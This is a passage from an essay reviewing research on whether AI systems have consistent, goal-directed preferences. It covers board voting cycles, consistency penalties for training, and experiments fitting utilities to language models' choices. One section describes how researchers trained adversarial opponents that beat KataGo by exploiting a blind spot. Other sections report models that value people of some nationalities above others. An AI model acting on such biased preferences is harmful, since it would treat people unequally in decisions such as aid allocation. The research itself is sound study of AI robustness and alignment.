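He begins with companies, which face fierce competition but often let their boards decide by majority vote. Majorities can have cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent. Three directors might rank three plans like this:

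| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board that votes by majority can have cyclic preferences, which make it exploitable. This happens if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Bales infers that being exploitable must do boards little harm in practice, or that voting has benefits that make up for it. He says the same of democracies, whose preferences change when a new party takes power.

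Suppose a consultant charges this board a fee to switch from X to Z, another to switch to Y, and a third to switch back to X. A majority favours each change. But all three directors would rather have X than X minus three fees, so any director who foresaw the scheme would have a reason to propose a rule against reopening decisions. A board with cyclic preferences can therefore avoid these losses by refusing to act on them, much as McClennen's resolute agent does. Bales doesn't show that successful boards often have cyclic preferences, and he presents the comparison only as suggestive.

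He next argues that there is no benefit in being immune to exploitation that never happens. To exploit an AI system with cyclic preferences about some rare mineral, someone would have to know about those preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the mineral. People who want to take advantage of others usually do it by lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market, and a perfectly consistent system would still be vulnerable to all of these.

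An inconsistent agent can lose out even without a determined adversary, though Bales is right that consistency offers little protection against one. The traveller who takes taxis round a loop of three cities loses $150 even though no driver knows about the loop, and the gym assistant falls for ordinary sales offers. The risk depends on how often the agent meets situations in which its preferences conflict. Bales allows for this in a weaker version of avoidance, on which AI will come closer to being unexploitable mainly in the situations it is most likely to meet.

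Consistency can also take a lot of computation. A system that keeps track of 30 yes-or-no facts about the world has to consider about a billion possible states, and ten more facts bring the total to over a trillion. Calculating exact expected utilities quickly becomes impossible. A system that only behaves as if it maximizes expected utility faces the same intractable problem, because any process that always made the right choice would have solved it in some other way. Bales accepts that a system could describe the world more coarsely or approximate the right choice. So the objection rules out exact maximization, which Yudkowsky never expected, but leaves open how close a system could get. It also applies only to complicated goals, since a program that always buys the cheapest item on offer is perfectly consistent and needs almost no computation.

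Developers could put the effort of making a system consistent into something else, such as teaching it about finance. People, too, seem to become more effective and more consistent by different means. They might study or make powerful friends to get more done, and go for a long walk and think to resolve their inner conflicts. This is a good objection to the idea that developers will work on consistency for its own sake. It has less force if training on outcomes makes systems consistent without extra effort.

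Bales's last objection concerns AI systems that design their own successors. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make its successor consistent, it has to drop one of these preferences. If it drops the last, and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the original system prefers C.

Suppose the system now has C and each swap costs a penny. A successor would pay a penny for A and stop. If the system stayed as it was, it could pay for B, then A, then C, ending up with C and three pence less. As long as a few pence don't outweigh its preference for C over A, it would rather go round the cycle once than build the successor. If it expected to go round thousands of times, the successor might become the better option. An outside developer who doesn't share the system's preferences doesn't have this reason to avoid building the successor,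 so the objection applies mainly to systems that reform themselves, as Omohundro expected them to.

### A superhuman player with a simple weakness

A Go program can be extremely skilled and still have a flaw that a weak player can exploit. KataGo plays far better than any human, but Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat it. They reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that this opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs can beat the opponent.

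Its main trick is to let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surround the ring KataGo has made. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help during the games.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from these attacks. In 2024, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack. But when the researchers trained new opponents against each defended program, the new opponents won most of their games, usually with a variation on the original attack.

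KataGo plays to win throughout and loses because it misjudges certain positions, so its losses don't show that it has cyclic preferences. They therefore don't refute the claim that training makes preferences consistent, but they weaken one reason for believing it. If enormous amounts of training can leave a flaw that makes a program lose whole games, we can't assume that training removes every flaw that costs a system a few pence. KataGo learned by playing against itself and rarely met positions like these, just as the bird in Omohundro's story had no ancestors that met shiny bumpers. However, finding the flaw took a program trained for the purpose, which fits Yudkowsky's view that people shouldn't expect to spot such flaws in advance.

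### Training for consistency directly

Developers can train for consistency directly. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes testing a model on invented choices and penalising it for violating the axioms. Andrews describes three penalties, each based on a theorem which ensures that a model avoids the penalty if and only if some set of beliefs or some utility function fits its answers. These penalties don't require anyone to label the answers right or wrong.

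The simplest penalty is for beliefs. The model gives a probability $p(E_i)$ for each of several events, and a bettor looks for the Dutch book that guarantees the most profit. If $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on event $i$, with a negative stake meaning a bet against it, the penalty is

$$L(p) = \max_{b}\; \min_{\omega}\; \sum_i b_i\big(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p(E_i)\big), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1,$$

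where $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in state $\omega$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. A bettor who stakes half a unit against each is sure to make 0.1, and can't guarantee more, so the penalty is 0.1. If the model lowers one of the figures to 50%, the penalty falls to 0.05. At 60% and 40% it is zero. It would also be zero at 1% and 99%, however dark the clouds, because the penalty doesn't depend on the weather.

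A second penalty applies to purchases, and equals 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index. The shopper who bought loaves and cheeses had an index of 0.8, so the penalty would be 0.2. The index can miss a violation when a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids this with probability one, if the model spends its whole budget and treats each choice separately.

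The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. A model divides a budget between tickets that each pay £1 if it is sunny and tickets that each pay £1 if it rains. Here are two possible choices:

| Budget | Price of a sun ticket | Price of a rain ticket | Sun tickets bought | Rain tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

These choices pass Afriat's test, because the smaller budget couldn't have paid for the first bundle. But suppose an extra pound is never worth more to the model when it has more money. Then buying more sun tickets at twice the price makes sense only if sun is at least twice as likely as rain. The second choice makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as sun, so no fixed beliefs fit both choices.

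Andrews measures such violations by counting only large enough differences between holdings. In each of these purchases the smaller holding is half the larger, so the violation disappears once he counts a difference only when the smaller holding is less than half the larger, which gives a penalty of 0.5.

An agent can fail any of the three tests because the tester decides in advance which options count as the same. Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and counting it against the model if its answers conflict. He also suggests having a second model search for problems that the first one fails, much as the specially trained opponents did with KataGo. A model with a perfect score could still be inconsistent on problems outside the test.

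Andrews reports several related results in *Revealed Rationality*, which contains no training experiment of its own. Betz and Richardson (2023) made language models' probabilities more coherent by having the models train themselves on synthetic data. Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to reduce a particular inconsistency in their predictions. The result most relevant to the avoidance premise comes from Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained models to forecast real events using reinforcement learning. The models' forecasts became harder to exploit with combinations of bets, although nobody had trained them for that. This is direct evidence that training for competence can make a system more consistent as a side effect. However, it may not extend to preferences, because incoherent probabilities are bound to be inaccurate somewhere, while preferences have no facts to match.

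Andrews stresses that the penalties don't determine a model's goals, which could be terrible even if the model satisfied every axiom. Developers would also have to decide which axioms to enforce. For instance, the third penalty would discourage a model from avoiding unknown odds, but some people would consider that avoidance sensible caution. Andrews notes that weaker sets of axioms allow it.

The second penalty would work against Thornley's proposal. An agent with a preferential gap will sometimes violate Afriat's condition in a series of purchases, so the penalty would tend to train the gap away and make the agent's preferences more complete. A developer could instead train the same model with Cullen and colleagues' reward, which would make its preferences less complete.

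## Experiments on the consistency of language models' choices

Andrews proposed training a model by giving it invented choices, but researchers can also use such choices to test how consistent a model already is. Since 2025, researchers have asked language models to choose one option from each of many thousands of pairs, fitted utility functions to the answers, and checked what those functions predict.

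### Fitting utilities to answers that vary

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks its words partly at random. An ordinary utility function can't fit an agent that takes A over B nine times and B over A once. Researchers therefore use random-utility models, which add noise. Each option $i$ has a fixed utility $u_i$. Whenever the agent compares two options, it behaves as if it added a fresh random amount to each utility and took the option with the higher total. In the version named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

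$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. If $i$'s utility is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Another version, named after Louis Thurstone, assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution.

With 150 outcomes there are 11,175 pairs. Researchers ask the model about some of them, usually in both orders because many models tend to choose whichever option comes first. They use the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, then use those utilities to predict the answers on pairs they had set aside. If the predictions are accurate, 150 numbers summarise thousands of choices, which is the kind of compression Shah described. Accurate predictions support the prediction claim, but only for comparisons among outcomes that already have a fitted utility.

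Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the method well known with *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 510 outcomes in 30 categories, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked models which of two they would prefer. They checked whether the answers formed cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A), whether models valued lotteries at their expected utility, and whether they traded one good for another at consistent rates. They reported that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, had stronger and more consistent preferences. Some of these preferences were unintended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

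In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting step with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They used four sets of outcomes: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and set, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every combination.

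Some of those predictions were easy. In the religion set, every model's three favourite outcomes involved saving 1,000 people and its three least favourite involved saving one. Anyone who assumed that models prefer to save more people could have predicted many of the answers. The policies had no numbers to compare, but the utilities still predicted 92.1% of the choices between them.

### Whether more capable models are more consistent

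Mazeika and colleagues asked models what they would prefer, but didn't make them act on their answers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten providers carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions, mostly from the website Quora, and answered it. In another, it picked one of two jobs from GDPval, a collection of work tasks from 44 occupations, and started on it. The researchers cut the jobs off after about a paragraph, without telling the models beforehand.

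The models preferred similar questions. They favoured questions that asked them to explain concepts, and avoided ones that asked them to recommend products, make ethical judgments or give honest answers that would be unwelcome. They most preferred questions that the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of text models write when they can write anything.

Wang and colleagues measured consistency by estimating how often a model's choices among three random options form a cycle. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Position bias could explain part of this correlation. If a model always picks the first option and the order of each pair is random, its choices are effectively random too. Two of the eight possible patterns for three options are cycles, so a quarter of its triplets will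 look intransitive. When the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the questions. On the jobs it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because intransitive choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for describing a model's preferences among tasks, but a model that always picks the first option is still extremely easy to predict. A function that assigns 1 to the first option and 0 to the second would predict all its choices, just as a short function predicts Shah's agent that always chooses an action beginning with A.

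Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested for inconsistency by gradually changing one feature of an outcome. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A, it should also prefer the improved version to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. After human and automated checks, they kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders".

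Each model compared every step of every ladder with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. For each ladder and comparison outcome, this gives seven figures for how often the model chose the ladder's version. The model passes if the figures never fall from one step to the next. For example, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90% is a pass, but if the fifth figure were 45%, it would be a fail. On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time. Here are the pass rates for the models tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer:

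| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more consistent, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one with or without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed 60.0% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency does not simply emerge as models become more capable, and that earlier work overstated it.

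The pass rates overstate how erratic the models are. To pass, a model must go the right way on six steps in a row. If it did so on each step 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 61% of the time. A model can also pass without responding to the ladder at all. If it always picked the first option, it would choose the ladder's version exactly half the time at every step, which counts as a pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its figures were unusually flat. A separate statistical test found a reliable trend in only 58% of its cases, the lowest share of any model.

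The failures still matter because the models contradict themselves. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But they sometimes chose that better version less often than the worse one when the alternative was something else. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where the same prompt almost always gets the same answer, so the reversals probably have more to do with how the outcomes are worded than with random sampling.

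These results count against the description claim if it means that one strict ranking fits all the answers. The evidence for the prediction claim is stronger. The researchers fitted a simple formula for each ladder and tested it on held-out comparisons. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's version and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the steps before fitting, the figure was 66.4%.

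Ajayi and colleagues also found that reasoning models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom. They suggest that models have absorbed human disagreement about freedom and religion from their training text. But only four of the 100 ladders concern life and species, three concern freedom and one concerns religion, so the wording of a few sentences could also explain the difference.

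The two studies may not conflict about capability. Wang and colleagues compared models across a very wide range of ability and counted cycles among quite different options. Those cycles could become rarer as models improve, even if models of any size still respond erratically to small changes in a single option.

### One noisy ranking or several

Random-utility models treat every inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking, and the noise is independent and of the same kind for every option, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 90%.

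The researchers tested seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 7 to 35 billion parameters each. The models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50, saying which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers posed the comparisons in four wordings and with the items in both orders.

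In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices were more inconsistent than a single noisy ranking could explain. The inconsistency remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

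Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and picks one at random for each answer. Bales's board of three directors works the same way if someone asks a randomly chosen director each time. Each preference in the board's cycle then appears in two thirds of the answers, although every director is consistent.

To test the idea, the researchers fitted a weighted mixture of up to five rankings to each model's answers and used it to predict the answers to held-out pairs. The mixture generally predicted at least as well as a single ranking, and did best on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings needed varied a lot. For the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, which favoured saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five. The figure for DeepSeek is less certain because the method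 became less reliable at five rankings when the researchers tested it on artificial data with a known answer.

A model with several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. Most of the models also needed more than one ranking to compare the populations of cities, where differences in values are unlikely to matter. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute such cases to confusion about particular items.

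The result also depends on the noise being equally large for every option. Suppose B always beats C, while A is slightly better than both on average but its value varies a lot. A might then beat C only 58% of the time, which breaks the condition even though the options have one ranking. If the noise follows a bell curve, unequal noise of this kind can't produce a full cycle like the one with the athlete. Noise that is correlated between options might, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled it out.

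If models do switch rankings, a single utility function can describe only their average behaviour. They would also lack the protection that Thornley's policy gives an agent with incomplete preferences. For example, a laptop buyer who ranked by battery life for some offers and by speed for others could swap A for B and then B for A−, the slower version of A, although neither ranking puts A− above A.

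### Position and irrelevant options

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to come next. If a model has to answer with the single letter A or B, and the letters score $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(s_A-s_B)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this rule is exactly a random-utility model with the scores as utilities.

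Every language model computes and compares utilities in a sense, but only one that also covers picking the next word of a recipe, so this version of the computation claim is nearly trivial. The model scores the letters that label the options, and the important question is whether those scores depend on the options themselves in a stable way.

Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve models with investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For seven open-weight models they read the scores directly. For five commercial ones they mostly sampled repeated answers. They fitted the function

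$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, both in per cent, and $\beta$ measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees. Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen 3 8B, with a $\beta$ of about 0.003, should take the second. Ministral 3 8B, with a $\beta$ of about 0.011, should take the first.

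This simple function accounted for between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores, after the researchers averaged out the effect of position. That is good evidence for the prediction claim within this narrow task, but not evidence that anything inside the network calculates $V$, because the researchers fitted the function to the scores without examining how the network produced them.

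After the same correction for position, every model preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and cycles were rare. But when both options were the same investment, nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. This bias doesn't affect the outcome when the options are identical, but it could decide choices between options of nearly equal value. An observer who saw the options in only one order would mistake the bias for a preference.

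Buchanan and Foster also added a third investment that was worse than the other two. In a random-utility model of this kind, a third option shouldn't change the odds between the first two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Every model violated it to some extent. Buchanan and Foster scored the violations on a scale where 1 means the odds didn't change and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Claude 4.6 Sonnet averaged about 0.5, Llama 3.1 8B did best with 0.92, and Gemma 4 31B did worst with 0.12.

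This condition is stricter than Sen's α, because a model can violate independence on every menu without its favourite changing. For example, if the odds of choosing A over B fall from 19:1 to about 6:1, the probability of A falls from 95% to 86%, but A is still the favourite.

The violations aren't sampling noise, at least in the open-weight models, because their scores are read without sampling. They don't look like Sen's cases either. No norm forbids taking an investment when a worse one is on offer, and the worse one gives the model no information about the other two, whose returns and risks it already has. Models with a strong position bias tended to have larger violations, which suggests that both come from the way models process a list.

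Training can reduce some of these effects. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow their function with $\beta$ set at 0.0045, and penalized it for responding to position or to dominated options. On new menus, its choices implied a $\beta$ of 0.0046, and it treated identical investments almost equally. But its independence score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. A second version with a much lower $\beta$ scored 0.95.

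Adding an option can have a more sensible effect when the options overlap in meaning. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested Jev, a commercial service that returns a probability for each option on a list. They gave it texts to classify, such as customers' messages to a bank, and measured the odds between the correct label and the most tempting wrong one before and after adding other labels. The study used nearly 300,000 calls.

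Jev doesn't always return the same probabilities for the same request, so the researchers ran each list twice and subtracted the variation between identical runs. Every kind of added label still shifted the odds, by 1.2 to 3 times that variation, even unrelated labels that received at most 0.1% of the probability. A typical shift could move a probability of 70% to 63% or 76%. Across all the banking messages, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed the top answer only 5% or 6% of the time.

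One test added a paraphrase of the wrong label. If the odds between the existing labels had stayed the same, the correct label would have fallen from 66% to 49%. It fell only to 64%, and the paraphrase took most of its share from the original wrong label. This violates independence, but a sensible classifier should behave this way, since a second name for a wrong answer doesn't make the right answer less likely.

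Other shifts are harder to defend. When Rajput and colleagues padded the list with unrelated labels until it had 255 options, Jev's accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed nearly all the dependence on the list, but Jev then picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. Perhaps the alternatives help clarify what each label covers, as the snails on the menu helped Luce and Raiffa's diner judge the restaurant. The test concerns judgments with a correct answer, so it doesn't show that preferences over outcomes depend on the menu in the same way.

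The way an option is described can affect a model's choice as much as the other options on the list. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two similar products in a simulated online store. The researchers varied the order, prices and ratings, and added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people did the same task. The order changed people's chance of choosing a product by 4 percentage points, the rating by 5, the price by 9.4 and the added lines by 9.9. In some models, such effects exceeded 90 points.

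Cherep and colleagues call the agents strongly biased, but a large effect on choices isn't always a bias. A shopper who maximized utility and cared only about price would always buy the cheaper product, so price would have the largest possible effect. A claim that a product is a best-seller may also give the agent information, much as the offer of cocaine did for Sen's guest. But the agent learns nothing about two products from the order in which it views them.

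Repeating the same question separates noise from a systematic effect, and swapping the order or wording shows whether the effect depends on the options themselves. To test whether a remaining effect is reasonable, a researcher needs to propose a reason for it and vary that reason separately. If an extra option matters because it conveys information, giving the model that information without the option should have the same effect. If a model leaves the last apple out of politeness, it should take the apple when everyone else has already eaten. The investments and bank messages don't involve norms, so they can't show whether language models also have reasonable preferences of the kind Sen described.

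### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

People usually work harder for a prize they want more. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the same is true of language models, using the utilities they had fitted to each model's choices.

The models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models, which were not shown the prizes, compared each pair of pieces in both orders, and the majority decided which was better.

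Across 8,400 pairs, leaving out ties, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The judges declared more than half of the pairs ties, so Zhou and Ackerman needed to show that better work was possible and that the judges could recognize it. They ran several other comparisons:

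| First prompt | Second prompt | How often work from the first prompt won |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a high-utility outcome | Offers a low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Offers no outcome | 40.5% |
| Offers a high-utility outcome | Offers funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |

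Urging the models to do their best produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made essays about 17 words longer on average, whereas offering a preferred outcome made them 0.3 words longer.

If effort had no downside, a utility maximizer would do its best for any prize it wanted, whether that was saving one person or a thousand. But the models weren't already doing their best, because they did better when urged to. If effort did have a downside, a maximizer should have worked harder for the better prize.

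Similarity between the prizes doesn't explain the result either. If utilities motivated effort, the preferred side's advantage should have grown with the gap between the two outcomes, but it showed no reliable increase. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. A small effect remains possible, since the preferred side won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, but the win rate didn't rise steadily towards that figure. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't lead to better work than a competition with no prize.

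The experiment can't show why prizes that weren't harmful had no effect. The models may have treated the sponsor as fiction. Training may also have taught them to write equally well whoever benefits, and a utility function over outcomes doesn't include that kind of norm about conduct. Harmful prizes did make the models' work worse, so they didn't ignore the prizes completely. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, rather than using each model's own ranking.

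The utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices failed to predict how hard the models would work. An observer who knew only the utilities would have expected better essays when more lives were at stake. The result is weaker evidence about whether the models compute utilities, because a model could work them out when asked to compare two outcomes and not use them while writing an essay.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found in this way are not necessarily a safety concern, even when they seem misaligned. That conclusion is too reassuring if people let models make decisions. A model that valued people of one nationality above those of another could do harm by choosing who receives medical aid, even if it put no extra effort into the task. Slama and colleagues (2026), whose results Zhou and Ackerman summarize, found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their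 preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

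## Measuring and predicting goal-directed behaviour in trained systems

Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to language models' choices, and these utilities predicted further choices well but did not predict how hard the models would work. It would be easier to forecast what a system will do over a long task if we knew how goal-directed it is, meaning how far its behaviour centres on achieving particular outcomes across varied circumstances.

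Goal-directedness differs from capability. Shah's imaginary machine contains the knowledge needed to bring about many outcomes but never acts on it. Goal-directedness also differs from consistency, since a language model that always picks the first option is perfectly consistent without trying to bring anything about. Pursuing a goal also doesn't require planning ahead. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The neural network that suggests its moves can play well without searching through possible future moves.

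### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasted two ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. In the intentional stance, we predict by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. Dennett thought we are justified in saying that a system has goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

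Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but that wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it starts heating when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer such as AlphaGo, a mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short and predicts a lot.

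Levine thinks the intentional stance is becoming more useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even the person running it will ask what it was trying to do. Ascribing goals this way supports the prediction claim but is neutral about what the system computes, because nothing inside the system has to represent the goal.

### Better than random choice

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number by asking how much better a utility function predicts an agent than random guessing does. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and knows which side the cheese is on. For a single choice like this, they predict that the mouse will take action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

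$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s]}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]$ is the expected utility of the action. This is a random-utility model with an extra number, $\beta$, for how reliably the agent picks the better action. When $\beta$ is 0 the agent chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is very large it almost always picks the best action. A similar rule covers series of choices by taking later choices into account. Of all the policies that do equally well by the utility function, the rule gives the most random one, so it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does.

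The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ with respect to $U$ is then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log_2 \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right],$$

where $n_t$ is the number of actions available at step $t$, and MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction gives that action a probability of 90%. Its average log probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Random guessing gets log₂ 0.5 = −1. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, one that always does so scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0. Scores add up over separate decisions, so ten choices at 90% would give 5.3 bits. The score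 is best understood as the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal instead of acting at random.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, with a negative $\beta$, because avoiding cheese so reliably is unlikely to be an accident. $U$ and $-U$ always receive the same score. The measure therefore can't distinguish a chess player who wants to win from Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse player, who makes the same moves while wanting to lose.

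### The choice of utility functions

Suppose another mouse always goes left, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If we allow only utility functions that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse scores 0, because no value of $\beta$ predicts its choices better than chance. If we also allow functions that depend on where the mouse ends up, it scores 1 bit, because a preference for the left side predicts its choices perfectly.

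If utility can depend on the mouse's actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. This is Shah's construction again, and it is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to its own text. They avoid the problem by leaving the agent's actions out of the utility function, and mention penalising complicated functions as an alternative. Leaving out too much causes the opposite error, because an agent can get a low score however strongly it pursues something that was left out.

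Even among utility functions over states, the one that best fits an agent's behaviour can differ from the reward it is pursuing. In one of the experiments, an agent crossed a 4-by-10 grid to a goal in the corner while wind pushed it towards a cliff. As the researchers widened the goal from one square to as many as four, the task got easier and the agent's goal-directedness score for its actual reward fell, because more policies could succeed by luck. But the score stayed high when they searched over many utility functions for the best fit. The best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the real reward does, and would lead an observer to credit the agent with a narrower goal than it had.

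An agent's means can also look like its goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, it will seem at least as goal-directed about tomorrow's outcome as about next week's. Researchers can therefore find evidence of goals more easily without waiting, but have a harder time knowing what the agent would do if tomorrow's outcome stopped leading to next week's.

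### Agents and devices

Random guessing is a weak baseline because the mouse that always goes left can score a full bit, even though the rule "it always goes left" predicts its behaviour just as well without mentioning a goal. Orseau and colleagues had earlier compared goal-based ("agent") descriptions with mechanical ("device") ones. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities while watching the system move.

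They tried this on a triangle moving round a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent mostly takes the shortest route to one of the balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it. From their figures, we can work out the odds for several paths:

| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
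| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route still counts as strong evidence of a goal because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. Random moves fit neither description well.

These verdicts also depend on which goals the observer allows. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course towards a different one. The device description fits this path far better if an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description fits far better if the agent may occasionally switch goals.

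### Whether models use the abilities they have

A mouse that gets the cheese 90% of the time might want it badly but have a poor sense of smell. To separate motivation from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

$$\frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0},$$

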